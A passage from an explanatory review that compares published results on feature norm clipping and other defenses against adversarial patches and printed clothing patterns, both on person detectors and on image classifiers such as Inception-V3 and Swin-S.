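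The improvement in the third row is large, at 21 points, and FNC did better against this outfit than any of the other eight defenses. The rendered version of the same pattern gave a similar result, with an AP of 22.30% with FNC and 4.40% without it. Clipping can evidently still weaken a pattern optimized for a network with quite different weights. But an attacker has no reason to choose that pattern, because the one made for all three detectors succeeds against FNC 98.44% of the time.

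In the second row, the detector with FNC missed the wearer more often than the undefended one did. FNC therefore does not guarantee that a detector is at least as safe as before, because an attacker can find patterns that work better with clipping than without it.

The outfit made for all three detectors had an attack success rate of at least 64.84% against every defense in the study, and over 80% when the wearer was seen from directly in front. The defenses did best when the wearer stood side-on, probably because less of the pattern faced the camera. SAC and NAPGuard, which use a trained network to locate a patch, probably found nothing to remove, since the success rates for all four outfits were identical to those against the undefended detector. FNC does not need to locate a patch, but that did not help it here.

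Two people of similar height are a small sample, and testing one set of clothes per pattern doesn't show how much the printing and tailoring matter. The main result is more credible because it agrees with the results from the rendered scenes. Testing more people would probably not lower the attack's 98% success rate enough to make the defense work.

### Other attacks on clothing, and a stronger form of training

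Li and colleagues tested FNC against two more clothing attacks, AdvTexture and AdvCaT, again with patterns optimized against each defended detector. They modified the public FNC code for these adaptive attacks, according to an appendix to *PBCAT* (2025). AdvTexture repeats a pattern across the fabric, and AdvCaT restricts the pattern to one that resembles ordinary camouflage. The table shows AP for Faster R-CNN.

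| Defense | Patch of usual size | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| APE | 47.9% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| FNC | 53.0% | 6.0% | 5.8% |
| Adversarial training, whole-image perturbations | 56.1% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
| PBCAT | 77.6% | 60.2% | 56.4% |

Of the ten defenses that do not use adversarial training, none did better than FNC against either clothing attack, although one tied with it on AdvCaT. Even with FNC, the detector missed nearly everyone.

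PBCAT, the method that Li and colleagues propose, trains the detector on small patches together with faint perturbations of the whole image. It uses the gradient to place the patches where they are likely to do the most harm. With training on square patches alone, AP was 35.4% against the patch attack and below 2% against both kinds of clothing. Adding the whole-image perturbations raised these figures to 72.8%, 24.9% and 19.5%, even without gradient-guided placement. Training on patches alone therefore transfers poorly to clothing, even though the detector learns from attacks instead of following a fixed rule like FNC's.

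PBCAT's figures come from its designers, Li and colleagues, and may be lower under a stronger attack. Detectors trained on whole-image perturbations kept an AP of 30.5% and 39.6% in Li and colleagues' tests, but only 5.97% in the study by Zhang and colleagues, whose attack did not require the pattern to be repetitive or natural-looking. Li and colleagues did not test PBCAT against that attack.

The two studies are not independent, since they come from the same group at Tsinghua University, share authors, and report the same figures for FNC against the ordinary patch. A mistake in adapting FNC to Faster R-CNN could affect both. Zhang and colleagues also do not give the value of α, which matters because the code for the successor method uses a higher clipping limit for object detection than for ImageNet. A better setting might improve the result for patches, but the AP of 0.91% would have to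 rise enormously for FNC to be a useful defense against them.

### How far the results apply to classifiers

Yu and colleagues designed FNC for convolutional image classifiers, so a failure on detectors doesn't show how fast its protection fades on a classifier. A patch has to outweigh the rest of the image to fool a classifier with global average pooling, but it can fool a detector by changing the result for just one region or a few positions.

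The attacker's goal also differs. To make a classifier answer "toaster", a patch has to produce strong evidence for a toaster, and clipping limits how strong that evidence can be. Hiding a person only requires lowering the score for "person", and an upper limit on feature norms does not stop the attacker from weakening features. This may partly explain why FNC removed so little of the attack's strength on Faster R-CNN, even at the usual patch size.

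Kang, Dong and colleagues (2023) independently tested FNC on classifiers in *DIFFender*, which introduced a defense that uses a diffusion model (an image generator trained to remove noise) to find a patch and repaint the area. They compared this defense with FNC and others on 512 ImageNet photographs that the undefended networks all classified correctly. The attacks were AdvP and LaVAN, the same two that Yu and colleagues used. An extended version, *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model* (2024), specifies that both attacks were adaptive, ran for 100 steps and used patches covering 5% of the image.

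| Network | Defense | Clean accuracy | Under AdvP | Under LaVAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-V3 (convolutional) | None | 100% | 0.0% | 8.2% |
| Inception-V3 (convolutional) | FNC | 91.0% | 61.3% | 64.8% |
| Swin-S (transformer) | None | 100% | 1.6% | 3.5% |
| Swin-S (transformer) | FNC | 91.8% | 6.3% | 7.4% |

The Inception-V3 results confirm that FNC gives a convolutional classifier substantial protection from a patch of this size. They may be somewhat worse than the results of the original tests by Yu and colleagues, although the raw percentages are similar. Of the images that the undefended network got right, 61.3% were still classified correctly under attack here, compared with up to about 75% in the original tests. One possible reason is that the attack here tailored each patch to its photograph, which also lowered accuracy in the original tests.

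A stronger attack might lower the figure further. In the same comparison, Inception-V3 with LGS classified more than half of the attacked images correctly, whereas the adaptive attack by Yu and colleagues had defeated LGS almost completely on ResNet-50. The networks differ, but a gap this wide suggests that the attack in *DIFFender* did not find the best patches against LGS, and it may not have found the best ones against FNC either.

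On Swin-S, FNC recovered less than 5 points of accuracy. Kang and colleagues attribute this to FNC's design, which is specific to the feature maps of convolutional networks. The normalization steps in transformers may also undo some of the clipping. Another defense, DIFFender, did protect Swin-S, which correctly classified 94.5% of images under AdvP and 85.9% under LaVAN.

Two other attacks in the study did not adapt to the defense. GDPA optimizes both the position and content of the patch, and RHDE searches for the best place to put a realistic sticker. Both did less damage to the undefended Inception-V3, but FNC also helped less against them, raising accuracy from 64.8% to 66.4% under GDPA and from 39.8% to 46.5% under RHDE. A defense that resists a patch of unrestricted colors may therefore offer little protection against a well-placed, ordinary-looking sticker.

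On FaceNet, a face recognition network, FNC made the attacks more successful. Accuracy under GDPA fell from 56.3% without a defense to 39.8% with FNC, and under RHDE from 42.8% to 39.3%. Kang and colleagues suggest that face recognition depends on a few local features, and that a defense acting on the whole image can disturb them. But accuracy on clean faces stayed at 100%, so any such disturbance caused errors only when a patch had already weakened the evidence for the correct identity.

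The extended version of the study also tested other defenses on Inception-V3 with patches of different sizes, but it did not include FNC in this test. When the patch grew from 5% to 15% of the image, accuracy fell from 84.2% to 34.8% with SAC, from 67.6% to 33.8% with Jedi and from 88.3% to 56.6% with DIFFender. Weaker protection against larger patches is thus a common problem, and FNC may well share it on classifiers, but no published study appears to have measured this.

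### The 2025 benchmark and later defenses

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* is the largest comparison of patch defenses, but none of the eleven defenses it tests clips feature norms. Z-Mask is the closest to norm clipping because it also relies on unusually large activations. It raised AP for people from 30.7% to 56.7%, averaged over eleven detectors and the patches made for them. NutNet had the highest AP, at 76.5%. It masks the parts of an image that a network trained to reconstruct clean images fails to reproduce.

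The benchmark rates Z-Mask, a defense based on large activations, as relatively robust to adaptive attacks, but this rating adds little to the evidence from Z-Mask's designers. According to its supplementary material, the benchmark tested Z-Mask and four other defenses with copies of the adaptive attacks their designers had used. The attacks on Z-Mask did not aim directly for errors that remain after masking. The benchmark also leaves attacks printed on clothes to future work.

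Members of the Tsinghua group have since combined a limit of this kind with adversarial training. The defense in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* splits the image into details at several scales. At each location and scale, it computes the L2 norm of three values that measure horizontal, vertical and diagonal detail. It then averages these norms over neighboring locations and blurs the areas where the average exceeds a threshold. An attacker can stay below the threshold with a fainter pattern, so the blurred image goes to an adversarially trained detector, which is better at resisting faint patterns. Under adaptive attacks, the combination's average precision (AP) was about 22 points higher than that of earlier defenses.

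The clothing experiments give some reason to try the same combination with FNC. The pattern that Zhang and colleagues made against FNC left the adversarially trained detector with an AP of 69.12%, and FNC weakened the pattern made against adversarial training more than any other. But the pattern made against both defenses at once reduced AP to 3.71% and 11.08% when each was used alone. Nobody appears to have tested a detector that uses both, or to have independently tested FNS, the successor that Yu and colleagues developed partly for object detection.
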